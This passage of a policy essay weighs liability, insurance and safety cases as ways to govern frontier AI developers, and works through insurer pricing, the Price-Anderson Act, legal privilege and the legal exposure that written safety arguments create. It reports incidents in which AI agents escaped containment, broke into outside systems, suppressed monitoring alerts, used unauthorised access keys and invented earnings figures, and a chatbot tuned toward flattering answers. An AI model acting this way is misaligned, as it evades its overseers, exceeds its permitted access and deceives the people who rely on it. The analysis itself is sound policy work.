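Liability also shares a weakness that the Hugging Face breach exposed in safety cases. A developer that overestimates its containment will underestimate what it may have to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit will do less to restrain it. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies most willing to press ahead will often be those that underestimate the danger.

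For these reasons, among others, van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Causation is hard to prove even for ordinary harms. If a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. If she does, she may have to work out whether the developer, a company that modified the model, or the thief is to blame. A case can take years or even decades, and by then the developer will have replaced the model many times. Most cases also settle, so other developers have few precedents from which to learn what reasonable care means.

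Weil accepts that judges would move too slowly, so he wants legislatures to set the rules in advance. His approach therefore needs new statutes too, though not a regulator that understands the technology. He also admits that lawsuits cannot address some harms. For example, if Meta published a model, Chinese developers learned from it, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a dangerous system, no court would hold Meta liable for the harm OpenAI's system caused.

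### The law and the lawsuits in 2026

Legislators have settled only a few of these questions. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. Air Canada had tried a similar argument when it called its customer-service chatbot a separate legal entity (JD Supra, *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*). AB 316 doesn't create strict liability, and a developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability. In 2025 the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have given victims access to providers' documentation for high-risk systems.

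*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, in the Journal of Tort Law, contends that a developer shouldn't escape liability just because the exact way its AI agent caused harm was new or obscure. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues, however, that broad foreseeability doesn't settle how to divide blame between a developer and a user, and proposes using logs of their interaction as the main evidence. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to develop negligence law. One of his proposals would let a victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something that would be a serious wrong if a human did it, such as theft.

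*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours liability that is "strict, limited, and exclusive" for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Victims would not have to prove fault, and only the developer would be liable, up to a limit. In the formula, this would raise q but hold down A, which is the bigger problem for catastrophes.

The current lawsuits mostly concern chatbots. On 14 October, Democratic and Republican attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be so agreeable that it reinforces users' delusions, encourages self-harm, gives harmful medical advice and helps people plan violence, including mass shootings, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Florida had sued over similar allegations in June. The states have yet to prove these claims. OpenAI says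 it has introduced protections for younger users and will keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

The eight states rely on consumer-protection law and on public nuisance, a claim that a company has endangered the public's health or safety. A state that sues over misleading safety claims generally doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of an individual's case. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They have also asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. If a judge granted that request, OpenAI would have to present something very like a safety case to a state court before developing such models. California's separate suit, filed in November, concerns the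 cyberattacks by OpenAI's models.

Private plaintiffs have filed dozens more suits, including some by families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's death. CNA reports that more than 30 concern the February mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. If those plaintiffs show that ChatGPT helped the attacker, the courts will have to decide, as in the worm example, when a developer must pay for what a user did to somebody else.

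### Safety cases as evidence of reasonable care

A safety case could help a developer defend against a negligence claim. In the worm case, it could show that the company had considered this kind of misuse, tested its safeguards against it and explained why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable. The court would probably compare the company with a prudent expert in the field. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests looking at whether the safeguards were robust or brittle and what human oversight there was, and a good safety case would cover both.

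*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) recommends that developers write a safety case for every major release that covers any unexpected abilities they found during training. The paper argues that this would improve safety and reduce the developer's legal exposure. Its main precedent is a 1932 case in which a court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer therefore can't defend a weak safeguard just by showing that its competitors' safeguards are equally weak.

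Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards already have some legal force. The U.S. government's AI risk management guidance, for example, suggests having a plan to halt development of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. They think companies without such a plan may already be in breach of their duty. This conclusion may go too far, because a court would treat the guidance only as evidence, and victims would still have to show that the missing plan led to their injury.

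Evidence of care does not make a developer immune from liability, because a jury can decide that a carefully documented decision was unreasonable. The documentation can also help victims if it records a danger that the developer then ignored.

Kierans and colleagues would also cap the liability of certified developers, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for nuclear power companies. The cap would make costs predictable but weaken deterrence further. In the example above, a $10 billion cap would cut the developer's expected payment for the catastrophe from $50 million to $10 million, and certification would have to make up for the lost deterrence. Weil rejects the nuclear comparison because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make an AI system of any capability safe.

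### Dean Ball's safe harbour

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a bigger reward for certification. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one and be audited every year in exchange for exemption from tort claims over harm caused by users' misuse. This safe harbour would not cover recklessness, deceit, gross negligence or harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it would not have protected OpenAI in the Hugging Face breach. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose its exemption, which Ball hopes would discourage companies from choosing the most lenient body.

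Ball compares AI to the telephone network, noting that if a criminal commits fraud by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. He also worries that juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards for AI and that plaintiffs would sue the richest company involved, however little it was to blame. He cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims.

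Weil and Arnold reply that developers can already present good safety practices in court as evidence of reasonable care. A full exemption would greatly reduce developers' reason to do anything their certifier doesn't require. In the worm example, the exemption would cut the developer's expected payment from $5 million to nothing, so the developer would save nothing by installing the $1 million filter if the certifier's standard didn't require it. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that safety practices would stop improving as a result. Weil and Arnold also think liability matters most for people like the worm's victims, who have no contract with the developer and so couldn't negotiate over the risk.

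Ball suggests two softer versions. In one, the exemption would apply only to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. But that would remove liability for harms a large developer can easily pay for and keep it for the largest harms, where bankruptcy weakens it. It would also block lawsuits over the smaller misuse cases that could serve as Weil's near misses. The other version would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, as a provision California dropped from SB 813 would have done. This version is better because victims could still rebut the presumption, so the developer would still have some reason to install the filter.

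Joining is voluntary under either version, so the offer has to attract developers. The Dispatch points out that the offer's appeal depends on courts being unpredictable. If legislatures made liability clearer, as Weil wants, developers would have less reason to seek certification.

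## Insurance as a form of oversight

A developer that fears lawsuits can buy insurance to cover part of the cost. The insurer loses money if the developer is careless, so it has a stronger reason to look for danger than an auditor who is paid either way. But few companies would buy insurance against claims that nobody can bring, and Weil and Arnold told California's working group that insurance probably won't work without liability.

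Companies often buy insurance because someone else requires it. Massachusetts made car owners carry liability insurance in 1927, and many business customers won't sign a contract with an uninsured supplier. When a company applies, the insurer asks questions and may inspect or test before deciding which losses to cover, up to what limit, on what conditions and at what price. A safer company should pay less, and the insurer can reassess it at each renewal.

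Withholding insurance can stop an activity. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives the example of Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the ships could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

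Insurance can also make companies more careless because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. To limit it, insurers make customers bear part of each loss, charge riskier customers more, monitor them and refuse claims from those who break the policy's terms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Whether they do depends largely on whether the insurer can tell safe customers from dangerous ones and price their policies accordingly.

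### How an insurer sets the price

Leaving out office costs and profit, a premium has three parts:

premium = expected loss + charge for uncertainty + charge for capital

The expected loss is what the insurer would pay in an average year. The charge for uncertainty protects the insurer if that estimate is too low. The charge for capital pays investors for money that the insurer must keep available for a bad year.

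Suppose a company's customer-service agent handles a million requests a year. The insurer runs 100,000 simulated requests and finds 10 costly errors, so it expects 100 errors a year. At $500 each, the expected loss is $50,000. The count of 10 could easily be off by 3 by chance, so the insurer adds 30 percent of the expected loss, or $15,000. It also sets aside $200,000 of capital, on which investors want a 5 percent return, or $10,000.

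Suppose a frontier developer wants $10 billion of cover against the catastrophe in the liability example, which had a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year. If the law made the developer pay without proof of fault, the insurer's expected loss would be $20 million a year. But some experts put the chance at 2 percent, so the insurer adds $180 million in case they are right. Investors want a 5 percent return on the full $10 billion, which is $500 million. All of these figures are invented.

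| | Customer-service agent | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Charge for uncertainty | $15,000 | $180 million |
| Charge for capital | $10,000 | $500 million |
| Premium | $75,000 | $700 million |
| Premium as a multiple of expected loss | 1.5 | 35 |
| Premium if a safeguard halves the risk | $37,500 | $600 million |

The small policy rewards safety well. If all three parts of the premium fall in proportion to the errors, halving the errors halves the premium. The insurer can confirm the improvement by rerunning the simulation.

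The large policy rewards safety less, because the insurer has to hold $10 billion however unlikely the disaster is. The safeguard in the liability example would save the developer $100 million on its premium and about $50 million in expected payments from its own funds. The total of about $150 million is three times what the safeguard would save without insurance, but less than the $200 million a year it costs. The insurer could still get the developer to adopt the safeguard by making it a condition of cover, as long as the developer could not do without the policy.

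The insurer also has no loss record to check the 0.2 percent against, and no simulation can supply one. An insurer can normally use the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes in different regions. If it had to hold only a fifth of the capital for this policy, the premium would fall to $300 million. Sharing capital this way is harder with AI because many customers rely on the same models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

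Even ordinary losses from AI agents can be hard to price. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. It was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because it left few records and might not behave the same way twice. Losses also vary widely in size. According to CSIS, a refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while an American company is suing Google for $110 million over false claims in its AI search summaries.

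### How the Price-Anderson Act insured nuclear power

American nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Utilities would not build reactors without protection from ruinous claims, and private insurers would not cover the whole risk. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to deal with this and has renewed it several times since.

The Price-Anderson Act requires each operator of a large US nuclear reactor to buy as much private insurance as the market will sell. Insurers formed a pool to provide it, and since 2024 the amount has been $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, even if its own reactors were not involved. These contributions would raise the total to about $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate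 victims further. The government originally provided $500 million of coverage itself, but Congress later replaced most of that with the operators' contributions.

This arrangement also gave outsiders reasons to check reactors. According to the blogger aashishreddy, the insurers' pool sent engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. Operators also had a reason to watch each other, because one operator's negligence could cost all the others money. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members. However, it is difficult to credit insurance for the improvement in safety, because a federal regulator also licensed and inspected every plant.

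| Condition in nuclear power | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| A few known companies create the risk | Yes for developers, but thousands of other companies put the models to use |
| An accident could cost more than one company can pay | Yes |
| Engineers know how the product fails | No, and the product changes every few months |
| An accident has a known place and cause | Sometimes. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its models within days, but investigators might never trace a weapon back to a chatbot |
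| The law says who pays | No |
| A regulator licenses every operator | Not in the United States |

The pooled contributions would be the most useful part to copy, because AI developers know enough to judge each other's safeguards. But they compete for customers and staff, and would not want rivals' inspectors on site. The pool would also have far fewer members. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues outline a private insurance layer of about $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If five developers split a $20 billion fund equally, each could owe $4 billion after another developer's accident. The whole fund would still cover only 2 percent of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

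*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear model by making insurance compulsory for events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have" caused them. Including near misses would give insurers some claims to learn from before a disaster. It would also require a definition of a near miss clear enough to prevent long disputes between developers and insurers.

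### The market in 2025 and 2026

Most businesses' insurance against AI losses is accidental, because their policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that it accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Many of the 37 co-authors work for insurers or brokers, and the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI cover and would profit from replacing silent policies with explicit ones. But some lawyers and brokers with less to gain also describe uncertainty about what silent policies cover.

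Insurers have begun to remove this accidental cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, one removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability policies. The others exclude only advertising injury, or only harm from a company's products and finished work. W.R. Berkley's much broader exclusion applies to claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed for exclusions this year and that state regulators approved over 80 percent of such requests.

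Insurers that file an exclusion may not use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to do so, and Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned insurers in October that it would tell clients to go elsewhere if they did (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times). But in November, Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk, said insurers were still excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

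There is a smaller market for explicit cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, with policies that pay if a model exceeds an agreed error rate. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC and Munich Re up to $50 million. These limits suit a company that uses AI in its business but are tiny for a frontier developer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright dispute. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo insures AI risks, told the Journal that billions of dollars of such cover "doesn't exist on planet Earth".

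Insurers have little power over frontier developers at present. A hospital may drop an AI product that it can't insure, but OpenAI can keep training models with $300 million of cover or none, because no customer or regulator has made larger cover a condition of training. Developers can also set up a captive, an insurance company that they own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered doing. A captive puts no outsider's money at risk, so no outside insurer has a financial reason to inspect the developer.

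Insurance that explicitly covers AI often comes with a standard. AIUC insures only companies certified against its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside tests every quarter. Fortune (2025) described the company's plan as combining insurance, audits and certification. A company that both writes the standard and sells the policy has a reason to keep the standard easy enough to attract customers, but it also pays claims when the standard is too weak to prevent harm, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not.

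Researchers have proposed requiring frontier developers to buy insurance. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has called on governments to mandate it, following the model of nuclear insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a narrow mandate, limited to catastrophic risks, that would encourage a few developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) and would ban pure captives (insurers that cover only their parent company). CSIS would start by improving incident data and prepare a federal backstop for later. California's SB 53 does not require developers to carry insurance.

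### Schwarcz and Wolff's argument

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers will do little to make most AI systems safer, even if stricter liability creates a large market for AI insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff point to cyber insurance, which has existed since the late 1990s and, they say, has largely failed to reduce its customers' exposure to attack.

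The first of their four reasons is a lack of data. Companies hid most attacks other than data breaches, so insurers could not tell how often these attacks happened. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 forced insurers to double or triple many premiums. AI incidents may be even harder to count, since AI's part in them can go unnoticed.

Insurers assessed security with questionnaires that missed important technical details, partly because brokers and customers resisted anything more intrusive and could go to a competitor. They set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. They also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked, partly because the lawyers they hired preferred not to record some of it in claims files, in case it came out in a lawsuit. Insurers kept their policies small because a failure at one widely used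 supplier could cause more damage than they could cover.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers will mostly help AI companies limit their liability rather than their risk. They make an exception for harms that are visible and frequent enough to be counted, such as crashes of self-driving cars. For other harms, they propose that governments require companies to report incidents, as California has begun to do.

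Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* defends insurers' record, crediting them with helping to make multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, a standard precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, but doubt that insurers know which of their requirements help most. Both claims can be true, because insurers can spread good practices that security experts have already identified even if they cannot identify new ones themselves.

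Trout and colleagues agree that past claims will be a poor guide to AI risk because models change too quickly. They would price policies mainly from tests of the customer's system, repeating the tests as the system changes. This answers the objection about data for the customer-service agent, where 100,000 simulated requests are more informative than last year's claims, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that no test can reproduce.

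The best argument for a mandatory mutual insurer is that it would not face the competition that led cyber insurers to keep their checks light. If the law required every frontier developer to join, none could leave over strict inspections, and the mutual could afford specialists because it would have only a few companies to inspect. But the developers would own the mutual, and they might all prefer a lenient inspector until one of them had an accident. The mutual would also have to hire from the same small group of experts that governments are struggling to recruit, and it would know no better than governments do which safeguards can contain a model more capable than any before it. A mandate could produce a well-funded inspector, but a public body that can stop a model would still be needed.

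### Whether an underwriter would use a safety case

Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a risk and at what price, are already collecting material for a safety case. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that they now ask AI companies for evaluation results, records of bias tests and descriptions of human oversight. They need little more for a customer-service agent, because they can get an error rate from a good simulation, and a structured argument about it would add cost without changing the price much.

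A safety case would be more useful for the $10 billion policy, because the underwriter has no record of past losses and must judge the developer's reasoning. The policy could cover only the scope stated in the safety case, so coverage would lapse if the developer released the model's weights or switched off a monitor. An underwriter who found a gap in the case could ask for a safeguard, raise the premium or refuse to insure the developer.

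The price would then show how much the insurer believed the argument. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer claims its model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a mass-casualty event. If such an event used up the whole $10 billion of coverage, the expected loss would be at most $1,000 a year. An insurer that still charged $200 million for expected loss and uncertainty would be treating the risk as 200,000 times higher than the developer claimed. Regulators could learn a lot from that gap if the insurer had read the case properly and was not just guessing high.

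Developers have a reason to tell insurers less, however. Help Net Security warns that a company's statements about its governance in an insurance application can become warranties, which let the insurer refuse a claim if they prove untrue. A developer that sincerely overestimated its containment, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach in July, could lose its cover after an accident. Its lawyers would therefore prefer vague statements, which are no use to an underwriter. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes cite safety problems that staff reported internally to deny executives liability cover. Executives who expected this might discourage such reports.

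A compulsory insurance law could reduce the harm to victims by requiring the insurer to pay them first and then recover the money from the developer, as some countries do for car accidents. The developer would still have a reason to be careful about what it put in writing.

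## Legal exposure from written safety arguments

Outsiders besides insurers can hold a developer to what it wrote. A good safety case lists the hazards the developer knows about and the weak points in its argument, because a reviewer needs both. After an accident, victims' lawyers, a state attorney general or a prosecutor can usually obtain the document and use it to show what the company knew and when. This gives developers a reason to write less candidly than a reviewer would want.

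### From a draft to a courtroom

Suppose an engineer drafts the containment section of a safety case and writes that a software server "might give the models a way out; nobody has tested this". A manager replies in the margin that the test can wait until after the training run. The final version says only that the environment is isolated, but the company's document system keeps every version.

Once the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records, and a court can penalise it for deleting the draft. An attorney general can often subpoena documents before suing anyone, and a prosecutor can do so through a grand jury. Private plaintiffs generally have to sue first and then request records in discovery, when each side hands over relevant material. These demands cover more than final documents. For example, a subpoena to OpenAI from the Alabama Attorney General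 (2026) defines a document to include "all versions, whether draft or final", along with annotated copies.

The company's lawyers then review the files, withhold what they consider privileged, and list what they withheld so that the other side can object. A judge settles any dispute. The judge may keep trade secrets out of public view, but the opposing lawyers usually still see them. At trial, the rule against hearsay doesn't keep out the engineer's note, because the plaintiffs are using the company's own statement against it. With the note and the manager's reply, they can argue that the company ignored a danger it knew about, which could support punitive damages. Without those documents, the plaintiffs might prove only that the company made a mistake.

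Evidence from one case can also be used in another dispute. In May 2026 a coalition of labour and civic groups used material from the trial of Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman to press California's attorney general to reopen his agreement on OpenAI's restructuring, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an engineer who told a lawyer about the server must still answer questions about it. The table shows how American courts would probably treat the papers around a safety case.

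| Document | Can the company withhold it? |
|---|---|
| Engineers' drafts and comments | Usually not, because they wrote them to decide whether to go ahead |
| An email asking a lawyer whether the draft meets a legal duty | Yes |
| Test results attached to that email | No, if they existed independently |
| A lawyer's edits to the draft | The legal advice, but probably not edits made for business reasons |
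| An accident analysis that lawyers commission for an expected lawsuit | Often, unless the company would have commissioned it anyway |
| A copy given to an insurer or outside verifier | Usually not, because sharing it generally ends attorney-client privilege |

Sending everything through the legal department doesn't reliably protect it from disclosure. After hackers broke into the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A court ordered the bank to hand the report over, partly because the bank would have wanted a similar one for business reasons. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. A safety case required by statute would be even harder to protect, since the developer would have to write it whether or not it expected a lawsuit.

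Some companies have asked courts to recognise a separate privilege for honest self-criticism. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to apply one to a cruise line's routine safety reviews. The court said companies already have enough reasons to carry out such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits. Those reasons may be enough to make companies hold reviews, but not necessarily to make people write them up frankly.

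### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group, over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

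The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tests models and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, but broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The second claim is public nuisance. California argues that unsafe testing's potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

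The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Public promises could create far more exposure than the incidents, depending on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together. If it counted a misleading assurance to each of a million users, they would owe $5 billion.

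Much of the state's material came from OpenAI. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher figure than it had published. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research paper from a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

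One of OpenAI's admissions resembles the engineer's note in the example. California alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped before the July attack. OpenAI wrote in its published account that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The company says it did not yet understand the wider implications in early July, when it was repairing the affected system. If that is right, its staff missed the signs, but an internal memo from May that spelled out the danger would make it much easier to argue that the company ignored them.

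The two sides also disagree about records. Bonta served an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), though IBTimes UK dates it to October. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI responded to the subpoena with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. California says the company refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

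OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Florida used a similar method in June. Its complaint cites OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had skewed toward overly supportive answers, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* reports that the state also alleges OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally as a defendant, which is relevant to other executives who sign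 safety documents.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, two months before California sued, OpenAI promised to disclose more and published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

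Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a little more investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, which would have included the Hugging Face breach, have no deadline. Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment* adds that legal and security obligations can delay these further. OpenAI's commitment to timely publication is therefore weakest for the most serious incidents, which are also the most likely to end in court.

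OpenAI published six reports with the framework and said the reports were not a full account. In one, a model that could not find some earnings figures searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission and then made up the figures. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet to cite as a source.

Fear of lawsuits may not be the main reason OpenAI had disclosed so little. It knew in the spring that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but said nothing publicly. According to CNA, it later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Bonta's subpoena also did not stop the company from publishing the October report and the later research paper. California has since quoted both in court, so whether OpenAI keeps publishing will be a harder test of how much it fears lawsuits.

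### What lawyers do to documents

Lawyers who want to limit this exposure can edit a safety case until it contains no useful doubt. An engineer might write, "The testers had nine days and never connected the model to laboratory software. Two of the five thought it would help a novice." After editing, this could become, "Expert testing supported the release decision." The edited version is true, but a reviewer reading it wouldn't know to ask about the missing test. Staff may still discuss their doubts, but next year's team won't be able to look them up. OpenAI's training guidelines call for a step to record dissent before a run, and staff may be slower to dissent in writing if they expect to have to explain it in a deposition.

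There is good evidence from the car industry that fear of legal exposure can discourage staff from writing candidly about safety. In 2014 American regulators published a 2008 General Motors presentation that advised staff to avoid 69 words in their reports, including "defect" and "dangerous". It suggested writing "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". An investigation that year into why GM had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. It also found that departments had communicated poorly and engineers had misunderstood the fault, so the missing notes can't explain the whole delay.

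Cybersecurity is a closer parallel. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often tell forensic investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, and that lawyers often limit who can see the report or prefer to have no report at all. As a result, victims get no report and the company learns less from its own breach, which weakens the cases for both privilege and candour.

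Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. This is a warning about institutions in general more than about lawsuits, because people can avoid unwelcome facts even without legal advice to do so.

### The case for a thorough record

Kierans and colleagues argue instead that written records can reduce legal risk. They rely on a study by Decker and Rauhut, who worked with judges, attorneys and insurers and found that thorough records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. A developer with no record of considering a hazard may also look careless, and one that destroyed the record looks worse.

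After the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation, new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010. Disclosure may not explain the whole drop, because claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, and patients got an apology and an offer as well as the facts. The study is also better evidence for candour after an injury than for writing down doubts beforehand.

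An experiment published in 2000 by the economist W. Kip Viscusi suggests the opposite. Almost 500 jury-eligible people read accounts of companies that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. The analysis did not protect the companies from punitive damages, and the mock jurors tended to award more against a company that had put a higher value on each life. Jurors could react the same way to a safety case that accepts a one in ten million chance of killing 1,000 people.

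Supporters of disclosure also point out that the law mainly punishes falsehood. Under SB 53, for instance, California can fine a large developer for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but not for admitting a doubt. California's suit only partly supports this argument. Its claim about misleading assurances depends on a gap between what OpenAI promised and what it did, so a company with modest promises and honest records would have less to fear. But its public nuisance claim does not require a false statement, and a frank admission that testing was dangerous would help the state. A developer can reduce its exposure to the first claim by telling the public what it says internally, but it needs safer testing to answer the second.

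### Ways to protect candour

The mildest remedy is confidential filing, in which the developer sends its full safety case to an agency that keeps it from the public. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Victims lose little under confidential filing, because a court can still order the company to produce its own copy. For the same reason, confidential filing alone does little to ease the company's legal concerns. The public cannot check the reasoning and has to trust the agency.

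Legislators can go further and limit what courts may use. Under a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, plaintiffs can't use a company's incident report to the government, or documents created solely to prepare it, as evidence, though they can still get the underlying logs. This protection suits safety cases poorly because developers also need them for their own decisions. To keep the protection, a company might write a frank version for the agency and a bland one for its staff, who would then lack the analysis they need to make those decisions.

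In aviation, plaintiffs in damages suits can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could protect reviewers' criticisms of a safety case while letting courts see test results, logs and the final decision. Victims could still show that a safeguard failed, but they would find it harder to show that somebody had warned the company, and might lose punitive damages as a result. The public would also learn less about why the company went ahead.

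Aviation's protected incident reporting began after a disaster that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes the names before sharing what it learns with the public. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not protected, so victims lose almost nothing.

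Pilots report to NASA, which does not employ them, whereas under OpenAI's framework the company decides which of its employees' reports to publish. The aviation system protects individuals, who rarely profit from a mistake, so an AI version could protect an engineer who reported a leaking test environment and leave the company liable for the leak. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve with so few frontier developers.

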